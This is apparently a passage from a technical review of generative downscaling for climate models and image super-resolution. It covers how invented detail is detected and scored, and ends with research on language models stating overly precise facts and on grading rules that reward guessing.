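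Rampal and colleagues included other global models when they compared generative models over New Zealand. They trained seven generative models and a plain U-Net on a simulation of 1960 to 2096, then tested them on 560 years of simulations that began with four different global models, which warm at quite different rates. Most of the generative models captured the change in average rainfall reasonably well but underestimated the change in extreme rain by the end of the century, even though their training data included a simulated future. Only one GAN and one flow matching model reproduced the change in extreme rain reliably. Both GANs were trained with a penalty for errors in the heaviest rain, so that penalty can't be enough by itself.

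### A small step beyond the training data

Testing a model on the 2050s after training it on 1961–1980 and 2080–2099 shows how it interpolates between two climates it has learned, not how it behaves in a climate warmer than any in its training data. *EnScale* trained a generative emulator on eight pairings of a global and a regional model, using years up to 2089, and tested it on 2090–2099. This is a mild test of extrapolation, because even in the pairings with relatively strong warming, the test decade was on average only 0.77 °C warmer than the last training decade.

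The emulator underestimated the warming over land by about 5%, and by at most 10%. This error is small, but the test also went only slightly beyond the training data. The emulator's general scores for the 2090s were very similar to those for the 2030s, which are within the training period, so someone who looked only at the scores would not have noticed the error.

One likely cause of the underestimate is how the data are prepared. Before training, the developers convert each value at each place to its rank among the training values there, and then to the matching point on a bell curve. They reverse this conversion on the network's output, so the result can't exceed the highest value in the sample that defines the ranks. If that value is 38 °C for some town, the emulator can never produce 39 °C there, however hot the global model becomes. The developers suggest this limit as one possible reason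 and say that stronger extrapolation would need a different conversion.

As a preliminary check, the emulator was also applied to two global models it had not been trained on. Most scores were within the range for the training pairs, but the temperature scores were worse.

### Data from an unfamiliar source

Conditions can be unfamiliar to a model even when the climate is the same. *Climate in a Bottle* (Brenowitz, Ge and colleagues, 2025) describes a diffusion system that generates global weather maps at about 5 km resolution from the date, the time of day and the monthly sea surface temperature. One network generates a map at about 100 km, and another sharpens it 16-fold. The sharpening network was trained only on output from ICON, a global climate model with cells of about 5 km.

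The researchers then gave this network coarse maps from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. For temperature and wind, whose coarse maps have similar power spectra in ERA5 and ICON, the sharpened maps had about as much fine-scale variation as ICON's own. For rain, the coarse maps from the two sources differ a lot, and the sharpened maps had less fine-scale variation than both ICON and a 3 km dataset for the United States. The test used only ten maps. Still, a user of this network's rainfall maps would get storms that are too smooth because of the source of the coarse maps, not the weather.

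A sensible response is to convert the ERA5 map into ICON's style before sharpening it, which the coarse network can do because it was trained on both datasets. But an earlier version of the network had memorised too much of its training data. When it converted one ERA5 map, it added an entire storm system in the South Pacific that was not in the original. Brenowitz and colleagues reduced the memorising by using less-trained copies of the network for the noisiest steps of the diffusion process, where the largest weather patterns take shape. The converted map then resembled the original much more closely.

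With this repair, the system's long-term trend is only half as large as the observed one, even though its input includes real sea surface temperatures. Brenowitz and colleagues attribute this to the limited training. The observed record contains only a few dozen El Niño events and one warming trend, so a large network can easily memorise them, and the measures that prevent this can also weaken the trend. This trade-off is a problem for anyone who trains a generative model on observations alone, because longer training doesn't add to the observed record.

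A model can learn fine texture from far less data than it needs to learn a trend. When a sharpening network was trained on four weeks of ICON output, one from each season, its results had nearly the same power spectra as those of a network trained on 3.75 years. A realistic spectrum is therefore very weak evidence that a model can project a change in climate.

### Training on simulated futures

The obvious remedy is to include simulated futures in the training data, which Benestad also made a condition of using emulators. The simulated scenario should be at least as warm as any users will ask about, so that the network interpolates. Based on the benchmark, this is enough for most models to project the hottest day well, but users should still expect projections of the wettest day to be too low.

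Training the emulator also requires a regional simulation of the future, which takes a lot of computing and doesn't exist at fine resolution for every region. The emulator then learns the regional model's errors. Rampal and colleagues state that the goal of their benchmark is to copy the regional model, including its biases, so an emulator that reproduced every bias could get a perfect score.

In EnScale's results for the hottest, wettest and windiest 1% of summer days, two regional models with the same global input differed by about as much as the machine-learning emulators differed from the model they were copying. Reducing an emulator's error further would therefore remove only part of the uncertainty about local extremes.

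### Letting physics do the first refinement

In *Dynamical-generative downscaling of climate model ensembles*, Lopez-Gomez and colleagues at Google first use a regional physics model to turn a global model's output into maps of the western United States at 45 km resolution. A diffusion model then refines these to 9 km. Every global model's output passes through the same regional model, so the diffusion model always receives the same kind of input, and the researchers could train it on simulations from a single global model.

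The generative model was trained on 2014–2094 from one global model, CanESM5, and tested on 2095–2097 from eight global models. Its error on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) was more than 40% lower than that of interpolation and two established statistical methods for every variable compared. It also preserved the changes in temperature and rainfall. For the worst 1% of summer heat stress, its error was over 40% lower than the statistical methods' and over 20% lower than that of the common way to save money, running the physics model all the way to 9 km for only half of the global models.

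The physics run from 45 to 9 km takes about 40 times as much computing as the run to 45 km, so replacing it removes more than 97.5% of the computing for each additional global model. The total saving is smaller because the diffusion model needs one full 9 km simulation to learn from. If a 45 km run takes 1 unit of computing and a 9 km run takes 40, then eight global models take 328 units with physics alone and 48 with the hybrid, plus the computing for the neural network. With 100 global models, the figures are 4,100 and 140. The hybrid is therefore most useful for large ensembles, but it still takes too much computing for groups that can't run a regional model at all.

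The physics step doesn't remove errors inherited from the global model. Regional models can make a global model's biases worse, so the researchers used global simulations whose historical biases had been corrected. The 9 km data they tested against came from the same regional model, so the test can't show whether that model's fine detail is right.

The test also does not show how much of the success comes from the physics step, because the diffusion model was trained on CanESM5's simulated future. CanESM5 warms faster than most global models, so that future probably covers most of the temperatures in the other seven, although the results held when the researchers trained on a different global model. Training the diffusion model only on the early decades and testing it on the 2090s would show whether the physics step can make up for missing future data.

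## Tests that flag invented detail in a single output

A flood planner usually has one map for one day, and a radiologist has one scan of one patient. Most of the tests described so far evaluate a model over thousands of cases, so they can show that it misplaces storms too often, but not whether the storm in a particular map is real. Developers can check individual past outputs if a sharper image of the same scene exists. Users of a new output usually have only the input and the output, so their checks can prove less.

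### Scoring an output against a sharper image

Satellite images suit such checks because different satellites and aircraft photograph the same places. In *A Comprehensive Benchmark for Optical Remote Sensing Image Super-Resolution*, Aybar, Montero and colleagues (2024) built the OpenSR-test benchmark around Sentinel-2, a European satellite mission whose free images have 10 m pixels in the visible bands. They paired each Sentinel-2 image with a sharper one from the same day, with 2.5 or 5 m pixels, then aligned the two and matched their brightness.

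The scoring uses three images: the model's output, the sharp reference, and the input enlarged by interpolation. If d is the distance between two images, by default the sum of their absolute differences, then

d_im = d(output, reference) / d(enlarged input, reference)

d_om = d(output, enlarged input) / d(enlarged input, reference)

d_im is 0 if the output equals the reference, and d_om is 0 if the model added nothing to the input. By the triangle inequality they add up to at least 1. The excess, H = d_im + d_om − 1, shows how far the output strays from the direct path between the blurry input and the truth. The three scores are

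improvement = d_im + d_om × (1 − e^(−0.8H))

omission = d_om + d_im × (1 − e^(−0.8H))

hallucination = e^(−0.4 × d_im × d_om)

Each pixel, patch or whole image gets the label with the lowest score. Aybar and colleagues chose the constants 0.8 and 0.4 to match the consensus of three remote sensing experts.

In the four-cell example, suppose the storm fell on A. The enlarged input has 10 mm in every cell, and its distance from the truth is 60.

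| Output | d_im | d_om | Improvement | Omission | Hallucination | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm over A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Improvement |
| Smooth map | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Omission |
| Storm over C | 1.33 | 1 | 1.99 | 1.87 | 0.59 | Hallucination |

The labels are sensible here, but they depend on a good reference. Suppose the sharper instrument blurs the storm and records 25, 5, 5 and 5 mm. The correct map, with 40 mm over A, then scores 0.45 for hallucination, 2.60 for improvement and 2.80 for omission, so it is labelled a hallucination. Aybar and colleagues had this problem with reference images from the VENµS satellite, which look smoother than their 5 m pixels imply. All three models they tested appeared to hallucinate more on those images.

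On every dataset, the two generative models hallucinated more than SuperImage, a network that gives a single answer. SuperImage added about half as much fine detail as they did and omitted more of the real detail.

### A low hallucination score and a useless map

Retnanto, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pretty Pictures*, tested whether these scores predict how useful an image is. They sharpened Sentinel-2 images of Hanoi to 2.5 m in six ways, from simple enlargement to their own network, SEN4x. A classifier then assigned each pixel to one of seven types of land cover, such as buildings or water. They measured its accuracy by intersection over union, which for each type is the area that both the classifier and the human labels assign to it, divided by the area that at least one of them assigns to it. The table shows the average over the seven types.

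| Method | Pixels labelled hallucination | Pixels labelled omission | Land-cover accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple enlargement (bicubic) | 23.6% | 57.2% | 0.278 |
| HighResNet | 27.0% | 38.8% | 0.387 |
| ESRGAN | 28.5% | 33.9% | 0.493 |
| SEN4x | 28.6% | 33.1% | 0.516 |
| SEN4x, late fusion | 29.4% | 37.3% | 0.500 |
| Swin2SR | 29.9% | 37.7% | 0.489 |

Simple enlargement produces the fewest hallucinated pixels because it adds no fine detail, but it also gives the worst land-cover map. Across the six methods, the rank correlation between a low hallucination share and an accurate map is −0.6, so methods with fewer hallucinated pixels tend to give less accurate maps. Ranking the methods by omission share gives almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy, and so does ranking them by LPIPS, which compares images using features extracted by a neural network. A developer who reports the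 hallucination share without the omission share can therefore improve the reported result by blurring the image.

The experiment doesn't show that invented detail is harmless. The classifier had learned from real sharp images, so blur handicaps it for reasons that have little to do with whether the image is accurate. Land-cover mapping also tolerates some invented detail, because an invented house in a district full of houses is still correctly classed as "buildings". That house would matter much more in a count of houses. The sharp images and the Sentinel-2 images could also be up to two years apart, so some of the "hallucinated" pixels may show real changes on the ground.

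### Asking a vision-language model

Pixel-by-pixel comparisons give the same weight to a garbled shop sign as to a slightly different patch of grass. Some researchers therefore use vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. *Hallucination Score* (Ren, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) gives OpenAI's GPT-4o the coarse input, the sharpened output and the true image. GPT-4o rates the output from 1 to 5, where 5 means little or no hallucination, and explains its rating. Content counts as hallucinated if it could not have produced the coarse input, or to the extent that a person would notice it as wrong. This standard allows new grass texture but not a changed face.

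To check GPT-4o's ratings, 11 people rated 276 outputs from three generative models. GPT-4o's ratings differed from the average human rating about as much as the individual people's did.

Blurry images also do well on this score. On a test set of 3,000 photographs, simple enlargement scored 4.67, and the three generative models scored between 2.54 and 3.36. Ren and colleagues trained one of those models, SeeSR, to keep the content of its outputs close to the true images. One version raised the score from 2.99 to 4.25, but a separate measure of image quality fell from 69 to 32. To avoid that loss, they had to reward quality as well, which gave a score of 3.85.

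Ryou, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *VHA*, replaced the single rating with many small questions:

1. A vision-language model lists things visible in the true image, from objects and text to colours and textures, and writes a question with a short answer for each.
2. It does the same for the sharpened output.
3. For every question, the researchers calculate the probability that the model gives the same answer when it receives the other image.
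4. They add up the drops in log-probability. A drop on a question about the true image indicates lost or altered content. A drop on a question about the output indicates an unsupported addition, and counts only if it exceeds a margin.

Suppose a sign in the true photograph reads BANK, and the model gives that answer with a probability of 80% from the true photograph but 2% from the sharpened image. The log-probability falls by ln(0.80/0.02) = 3.7, a large contribution to the score that a user can trace to the sign.

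For the comparison with human judgement, 200 people rated 540 outputs from six generative methods, with about 20 ratings for each output. These are the rank correlations with the average human rating:

| Measure | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| LPIPS | 0.08 |
| Pixel error (PSNR) | 0.16 |
| Distance between CLIP image features | 0.28 |
| Vision-language model, simple request for a rating | 0.50 |
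| Vision-language model, Hallucination Score prompt | 0.54 |
| VHA | 0.62 |
| VHA+, a small network trained to predict VHA | 0.66 |

Ryou and colleagues ran all the vision-language methods on Qwen3-VL, a fairly small open model, so the 0.54 does not come from the original Hallucination Score with GPT-4o. They compared VHA's thresholds on the same 540 images, which gives VHA a slight advantage, but the correlation stayed between 0.59 and 0.62 whatever thresholds they used. VHA takes 101 seconds per image pair, and VHA+ takes 17 milliseconds.

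A correlation of 0.66 is high enough to compare methods over hundreds of images, but too low to establish that any single image is free of invented detail. Simple enlargement scored better than all six generative methods on both of the researchers' test sets. The raters judged everyday photographs, so the result may not apply to scans, where a layperson can't recognise a false lesion.

### Planting the errors

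Invented detail is hard to detect in medical images because labelled examples are scarce, since even experts rarely agree on which parts of an image are invented. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by planting the errors themselves. They degraded 1,450 high-quality brain scan slices to imitate a cheap low-field scanner, then had a diffusion model restore each slice three times. One restoration was normal, and the other two contained errors in one to three known patches.

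A diffusion model of this kind nudges the image towards agreement with the measurement at every step. To create an intrinsic hallucination, which contradicts the measurement, the researchers reversed the nudge inside the chosen patch. For an extrinsic one, they kept the patch consistent with the measurement but pushed it away from the true image. Inside the patches, the overlap between tissue types in the restored and true images fell from 0.86 to 0.36. Two experts who tried to tell the altered images from normal restorations were right 50.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

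The planted errors can be used to test scores that compare an output with the truth. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen hallucinated image as worse than a randomly chosen clean one. Random ranking gives 0.5. LPIPS had an AUC of 0.51 for intrinsic errors and 0.50 for extrinsic ones. A multi-scale version of the common structural similarity score had an AUC of 0.79 for intrinsic errors but 0.21 for extrinsic ones, so it usually rated images with extrinsic errors as better than clean ones.

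Averaging over the whole image is part of the trouble. Suppose an image has 100 patches that each differ from the truth by 0.05, except for one hallucinated patch that differs by 0.5. The average is 0.055. A slightly blurred image that differs by 0.06 everywhere has a higher average, so it looks worse. Kim and colleagues' own score, SHAFE, uses a weighted average instead, with weights

w_i = e^(δ_i/τ) / Σ_j e^(δ_j/τ)

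where δ_i is the difference in patch i and τ controls how strongly the worst patches dominate. With τ = 0.1, the hallucinated image scores 0.26 and the blurred one still scores 0.06. In the benchmark, one version of SHAFE reached an AUC of 0.81 for intrinsic errors and 0.75 for extrinsic ones. On 300 real restorations that people had labelled, the AUC ranged from 0.58 to 0.79, depending on which network supplied the features.

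Kim and colleagues also trained a detector that receives only the measurement and the restored image, not the truth. Its AUC was 0.91 for intrinsic errors, 0.77 for extrinsic errors and 0.73 for real restorations. Extrinsic errors agree with the measurement, so the detector probably identified them by learning which brain structures are unusual or by picking up traces of the procedure used to plant the errors. Neither would help with an invented detail that is as likely as the truth. In the four-cell example, storms over A and C are equally common and realistic, so even the best possible detector would have an AUC of 0.5.

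### Re-coarsening the output

Without a reference, the simplest check is to turn the output back into an input:

1. Apply the forward map, the step that turns a fine image into a coarse one, to the output.
2. Subtract the actual input.
3. Flag any difference larger than the noise in the input.

A sharpened image, when reduced to the resolution of its input, should match that input. Wald, Ranchin and Mangolini proposed this requirement for satellite images in 1997, and OpenSR-test has a separate set of scores for it, covering brightness, colour and position. When Aybar and colleagues applied it to their three models, they found that the diffusion model had moved features by more than one 10 m input pixel.

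The check catches intrinsic hallucinations but misses invented detail that averages back to the input. The sampled map with 40 mm over C passes with a difference of exactly zero, although there is a 75% chance that its storm is in the wrong cell. Passing doesn't raise the chance that the storm is over C, because all four storm maps pass equally well. If developers build the constraint into the model, so that its output always averages back to the input, every output passes.

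An output can also fail this check without containing fabricated detail. The check needs the right forward map, which Aybar and colleagues note is usually unknown for satellite images, so they use a standard interpolation by default. In climate work, a model that corrects a global model's bias is meant to produce output that doesn't match its input.

Users can also run the test one scale up by coarsening the input again, letting the model restore it, and comparing the result with the original input, which serves as the truth. Sarmad, Kampffmeyer and Salberg (2025) used this idea in *DiffFuSR* to train a network for Sentinel-2's coarser bands, for which no sharper reference existed. The test works only if coarse and fine detail are linked in the same way at both scales. For example, a model that can place a weather front within a 400 km block may be unable to place a thunderstorm within a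 100 km one.

DiffFuSR also shows why agreement within an output can be weak evidence that a detail is real. A diffusion model sharpens the red, green and blue bands to 2.5 m, and a second network then uses them to guide its sharpening of the remaining bands. If the diffusion model invents a building, the building's outline can pass into the other bands, and a user comparing the bands would then find it in all of them.

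### Mapping where the samples differ

A generative model that accepts random numbers allows another check:

1. Generate many outputs from the same input.
2. Calculate the standard deviation at every pixel.
3. Treat detail in areas of high variation as unsupported.

If the model of the four cells is calibrated, any given cell gets 40 mm in a quarter of the samples and none in the rest. The standard deviation in every cell is then 40 × √(¼ × ¾) = 17.3 mm, well above the average of 10 mm. This spread correctly flags the storm over C as one possibility among several, which re-coarsening can't do.

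The result depends on the model having the right probabilities. The overconfident model that puts storms only over A and B has a standard deviation of 20 mm there and zero in C and D. The variation map would mark C and D as reliably dry, although half of all storms fall there. A model that always chooses C has no variation anywhere. Iagaru and colleagues likewise object that if a model's outputs fall outside the range of realistic truths, or its probabilities are off, a hallucination can appear on the variation map as a confident feature.

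In their experiment with handwritten digits, a network that had never trained on the digits 1, 3 and 4 turned a blurry 4 into a 9. The researchers blurred that false 9 again, added noise in 50 different ways and ran the network on each version. All the results were closer to the 9 than to the original 4. A user who judged reliability by how much the answer varied would have trusted the 9.

A pixel-by-pixel map also doesn't show how values in different places are related. A model that draws each cell independently gives the same 17.3 mm everywhere, although many of its maps have no storm. Comparing a few complete samples side by side makes this easy to see.

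Before anyone relies on a variation map, its developers should check the model on past cases, using rank histograms or the ratio of spread to error. Including samples from separately trained copies of the model also helps. ESA Φ-lab, the European Space Agency's innovation laboratory, reports that its OpenSR project releases confidence metrics with its models so users can judge whether a sharpened image suits their problem. Those metrics also need to be checked on past cases.

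### Searching for other truths that fit the input

Iagaru and colleagues propose a check that doesn't involve the model at all. It estimates how different the possible truths are for a given input:

1. Collect a library of real fine images and calculate the coarse version of each.
2. Keep the images whose coarse versions match the new input to within the noise. These make up an estimate of the feasible set.
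3. Find the two images in the set, x and x′, that differ most.
4. Have an expert look at both.

The distances from an output z to x and x′ add up to at least the distance between x and x′, so z must be at least half that distance from one of them. This bound holds for any method. The planner could apply it to a library of ten past days with a coarse value of 10 mm. The chance that all ten storms fell in the same cell is about 4 in a million, so the library almost certainly contains two maps that are 80 apart, and any single map is at least 40 away from one of them. The planner would know, before anyone generated a sharp map for that day, that any such map could be that far from the truth.

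The estimate can only be too small, because a library never contains every possible truth. With two past days instead of ten, there is a one in four chance that both storms fell in the same cell. The search would then find no difference, which would be falsely reassuring. Iagaru and colleagues proved that the estimate approaches the true value as the library grows, if the library samples every kind of realistic image.

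This limitation is serious for large images. The search failed on the fastMRI brain scans because no two were similar enough. It worked much better on satellite images after the researchers cut 179 sharp scenes into more than 160,000 patches, each 16 pixels (40 m) across. Many patches that differed in fine detail had nearly the same coarse version. The search could then find two very different versions that both fit the input for many patches of a scene, though it found no second version for others.

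This experiment used only the first output of the diffusion model for Sentinel-2 images. That output's worst-case error on a patch was close to the theoretical minimum. An output that close to the minimum has to be about midway between the possible truths, so the model mostly left out sharp detail. However, cutting the scene into patches removes each patch's surroundings, so the possible truths found by the search included farmland in the middle of a forest. That is consistent with the coarse pixels but unlikely, and the search doesn't estimate how likely each possible truth is.

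### Replacing one detail

A radiologist usually has a narrower question, such as whether a particular cyst is real. For that, Iagaru and colleagues describe a manual test:

1. Confirm that the output is realistic and passes re-coarsening.
2. Choose an alternative for the doubtful detail, such as normal tissue from another scan, and work out the change it would make to the output.
3. Remove the part of that change that would show up in the measurement.
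4. Blend what is left into the output.
5. Look at the result. If it is still realistic and clearly different, the measurement can't decide between the two versions. If it no longer looks real, the original detail has support.

The planner can do this by hand for the sampled map, to check whether the storm could have been over A instead of C. Moving it changes A by +40 mm and C by −40 mm, which averages zero, so there is nothing to remove. The new map has a single storm over A and looks like a real day, so the storm's position in the sampled map has no support.

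The same test can check whether there was a storm at all. This time the change is −40 mm in C, which lowers the average by 10 mm. Adding 10 mm to every cell removes this visible part of the change and gives a map with 10 mm everywhere. No real day of this kind looks like that, so the planner can be sure that a storm fell somewhere. None of the other checks separates the supported part of a detail from the invented part so directly.

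In the satellite experiment, Iagaru and colleagues replaced buildings in good condition with damaged ones, and the result still looked real, so no method can tell the condition of those buildings from the 10 m image alone. But when they tried to remove a group of houses, the part of the change that the satellite would not detect only blurred them, so any method consistent with the image must put something like houses there. In brain scans, they could add or remove small blood vessels without leaving a visible trace in the U-Net's output.

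The method requires a known, linear forward map, which rules out many real sensors and any comparison between a global climate model and the actual weather. It also takes an expert's time, and it tests only the alternatives that the expert thinks of.

### Error bounds from labelled examples

Conformal prediction, which researchers also apply to text, turns any model's output into a range with a guaranteed hit rate. It needs past cases with known truth that the developers did not use for training:

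1. Run the model on n such cases and record its absolute error on each.
2. Choose the hit rate, 1 − α, for example 90%.
3. Sort the errors and take the one at position k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For a new input, report the model's output plus or minus q.

With 99 past cases and a hit rate of 90%, q is the 90th smallest error. The guarantee holds because, if the new case comes from the same conditions as the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any position in the sorted list of all n + 1 errors. The probability that it is among the k smallest is therefore at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. This argument makes no assumptions about the model, so a bad model gets wide ranges, but they still contain the truth as often as promised.

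The promised coverage is an average over all cases, so the range can still miss rare events. For the smooth map with 10 mm in every cell, the error in a given cell on any day is 10 mm with probability 75% and 30 mm with probability 25%. A 90% range is 10 ± 30 mm, or 0 to 40 mm since rain can't be negative, which is correct but almost useless to the planner. A 70% range is 0 to 20 mm. It contains the truth on 75% of days, more than promised, but misses every storm because storms bring 40 mm.

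The sampled map is more misleading. In a given cell, the map and the truth are both dry with probability 9/16 and both wet with probability 1/16, so the error is zero 62.5% of the time. If the planner asks for a 60% range, q is zero, and the report gives 40 ± 0 mm for C. The guarantee holds because most cells are dry and the map usually shows them as dry. But where the map shows a storm, there actually is one only 25% of the time.

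Calibrating each kind of cell separately fixes this. Among the cells where the map shows a storm, the error is 40 mm three times out of four, so the 60% range becomes 0 to 80 mm. The planner then knows that the storm over C may not exist. But each group needs enough past cases of its own, and there may be very few for heavy rain or small tumours.

On a map with 16,384 cells and a 95% range for each, the true value will fall outside the range in about 819 cells on average, and those cells may all be in one valley. Using the largest error anywhere on the map as the score makes the ranges cover the whole map at once, but also makes them much wider.

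The guarantee no longer holds when conditions change, so ranges set with errors from 1981–2000 may not be reliable for 2050. In the CORDEX benchmark, nearly all the models trained on past data underestimated the warming of the hottest day. Ranges based on past errors would therefore be centred too low for the future, and the method would not flag this.

### Measuring again

New data can settle details that the input leaves undetermined. If a rain gauge in C reads zero, the storm over C is false, however good the model is. If a gauge in D reads zero, the probability that the storm is over C rises only from a quarter to a third. A gauge is strong evidence only about its own location, and it can miss a small shower even within its own cell.

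The new measurement must be independent of the old one. If the weather service used the same gauge to produce the coarse input, agreement with it proves little. A second MRI scan that skips the same frequencies as the first leaves the same gap, and the same software is likely to fill it in the same way. A radiologist learns more from a slower scan or a different type of image. Hakim and colleagues ruled out the apparent lesions in two patients' temporal lobes this way.

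More coarse data can also help if it divides the scene differently. Suppose A and C form the western half of the coarse cell, and a second satellite image has its grid shifted half a cell to the east. If the shifted cell over B and D records no rain, the storm must have been in A or C. SEN4x does this by combining eight slightly offset Sentinel-2 images of the same place. It was more accurate for land cover than Swin2SR, a similar network that uses one image (0.516 against 0.489), and had slightly fewer hallucinated pixels. HighResNet also combined eight images but modeled sharp images less well, and it did worse than both.

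The table lists the checks with what each one requires, what it guarantees and what it misses.

| Check | Data needed | Guarantee | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a reference (OpenSR-test, SHAFE) | The true fine image | None for new outputs | Poor references; hallucination scores that reward blur |
| Vision-language model (Hallucination Score, VHA) | The true fine image | None; rank correlation with people of about 0.6 for VHA | Rewards blur; researchers tested it on everyday photographs |
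| Trained detector (HalluGen) | Labelled or planted errors | None | Invented details as likely as the truth |
| Re-coarsening | The input and the forward map | A failure proves a conflict with the input, if the forward map is right | Anything that averages out, such as a misplaced storm |
| Variation between samples | Many outputs for one input | None, unless the model is calibrated | Errors that all the samples share |
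| Feasible-set search | A large library of real fine images | Any output is at least half the set's width from one possible truth | Small libraries; gives no probabilities |
| Replacing one detail | A known linear forward map and an expert | A realistic replacement shows that the input can't decide | Alternatives that nobody tries |
| Conformal prediction | Past cases with known truth, from the same conditions | The range contains the truth at the stated rate, on average | Rare events and changed conditions |
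| Independent measurement | A gauge, a second scan or a different sensor | Direct evidence at the place measured | Places without a measurement; errors of the instrument |

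## Invented specifics in text, numbers and simulated survey answers

A language model can add unsupported detail to a sentence much as a diffusion model adds it to a rain map. It may give a market's size as "$4.73 billion" when the evidence supports only "a few billion", or a drug dose to the nearest 50 mg when its training data support only a broad range. Researchers who work on text have their own terms for this. The comparison with images is not theirs, but it is close, because "a few billion" is like the coarse rainfall value and "$4.73 billion" is one of many fine values that fit it.

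A nurse can't act on a broad dose range and will probably look the dose up, but may simply give the drug if the text says "350 mg".

### One question with several correct answers

It is correct to say that Barack Obama was born in 1961, in the early 1960s, or in the twentieth century. These answers differ in granularity, meaning how finely they divide up the possibilities. A coarser answer is more likely to be right but gives the reader less information.

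Obama's exact birthday, 4 August 1961, appears in so many documents that a large model will rarely get it wrong. Models are less reliable about less famous people. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, asked ChatGPT when Mark Bils was born, and its answers included 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958. These all have the right year but the wrong day and month, since he was born on 1 December 1958.

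Most tests of factual knowledge compare an answer with a single reference, so a correct but less specific answer, such as "1958" when the reference is a full date, can count as wrong. Yona and colleagues built a test of 12,452 questions, each with a list of correct answers ordered from fine to coarse. An answer is accurate if it matches any of them, and its informativeness score is e^(−λ(i−1)), where i is the position of the match in the list and λ sets how fast the score falls. The models' ordinary answers gained little from the more lenient marking, because they nearly always gave full detail whether or not it was right. Yona and colleagues then sampled several answers to each question and had a model return what they had in common, which might be only the year. This raised accuracy by nearly 20 percentage points on average.

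The choice of λ is arbitrary. For dates, Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, measure information by how much an answer narrows down the time:

G = log(1000 / w) / log(1000 / (1/365))

Here w is the width of the answer in years, and an answer that covers a millennium counts as no information. A correct answer scores 1 for an exact day, 0.54 for a year, 0.36 for a decade and 0.18 for a century. A wrong answer scores −1 whatever its width, and "I don't know" scores 0.

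Suppose someone asks a model for the birthday of a minor politician born in 1961. The model's best guess at the exact date has a 30% chance of being right, and an answer that covers a longer period is more likely to be right. The table gives the expected scores, counting the early 1960s as four years. The last column gives the scores on an ordinary exam, where only the full date earns credit and errors are not penalized.

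| Answer | Chance of being right | Information if right | Expected score | Expected score on an ordinary exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A full date | 30% | 1 | −0.40 | 0.30 |
| 1961 | 90% | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0 |
| The early 1960s | 95% | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0 |
| The twentieth century | 100% | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0 |
| I don't know | | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The year is the best answer for the reader, and the full date is the best answer for the exam.

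### Why exams reward an exact guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most of the field uses the second kind of scoring. They checked ten popular benchmarks and found nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave partial credit. Under right-or-wrong grading, any guess that might be correct has a higher expected score than no answer. A model can therefore score higher by answering "September 30" than "Sometime in autumn", and developers who tune their models to such benchmarks will get models that guess.

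"Why Language Models Hallucinate" describes a test in which DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, was asked for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn.

Besides grading, their explanation involves the first stage of training, in which a model learns to reproduce the statistics of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work one out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, they expect a model to be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays after this stage. Later training could in principle remove these errors. OpenAI, where Kalai works, points out in its summary of the research that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer.

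The proposed remedy is to state a confidence target t in each question and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If p is the chance of being right, the expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With a target of 75%, the penalty is 3 points, and the 30% guess at the politician's birthday would lose 1.8 points on average. Kalai and colleagues want the established benchmarks to adopt the rule, because one more specialised hallucination test would count for little against all the others. A later version of their argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), appeared in *Nature*.

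The rule makes "I don't know" a sensible answer, but it gives no partial credit for "1961". A benchmark meant to encourage models to give the year would also need a graded score like Ellinger and Groh's.

### Making answers coarser

Ellinger and Groh tried to train this behaviour directly. For each question about when or where a famous person was born or died, they sampled 20 answers from a model and took the most precise value that at least 16 agreed on, such as a year or a country. They then trained the model to give that value, or to say "I don't know" if the answers had too little in common.

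The experiment used four models with about 1 to 31 billion parameters. One of them, Ministral 3 3B, got 38% of the dates right before training. Cutting its dates down to the year, without any training, raised that to 75%, so about 60% of the answers marked wrong contained the right year.

A single cut-off for all dates also discards the exact dates that a model gets right. The trained versions of the three smaller models beat the best single cut-off on the information score, though the difference was negligible for the smallest model's dates. The largest, Gemma 4 31B, did worse after training than with the cut-off (0.16 against 0.30 for dates). On other kinds of question, training raised its accuracy but also replaced many refusals with wrong answers. The method isn't yet a general fix, and it may not carry over to the much larger models most people use.

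Samples can also agree on a false answer. If a model gives the same false year 16 times out of 20, this procedure trains it to state that year more firmly. The rain model that always puts the storm in C has the same fault.

Other researchers edit the model's text without changing the model. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, split a long answer into single claims and have the model rate its confidence in each. For every doubtful claim, the model writes a series of vaguer versions, and the most specific one with confidence above a threshold is kept. One of their examples comes from the 2023 launch of Google's chatbot Bard. Bard's output credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system, which was wrong by nearly two decades, and Alphabet lost roughly $100 billion in market value. Without the claim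 to be first, the sentence would have been true and still informative.

Goren and colleagues tested five models on two sets of questions that call for long answers. They plotted the share of false claims against the amount of information kept. Coarsening improved the area under that curve by up to 36% compared with deletion.

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, found a much smaller advantage. They edited GPT-5.4's answers to 2,280 prompts. The answers contained 11,705 claims. Their measure of retained detail counts a coarsened claim as 0.6 of the original.

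| Treatment of the draft | Remaining claims that the evidence supports | Detail kept |
|---|---|---|
| No editing | 92.3% | 100% |
| Refuse whole answers that look doubtful | 98.3% | 62.9% |
| Delete doubtful claims | 98.8% | 92.5% |
| Coarsen doubtful claims, or delete them if that isn't enough | 98.7% | 93.8% |

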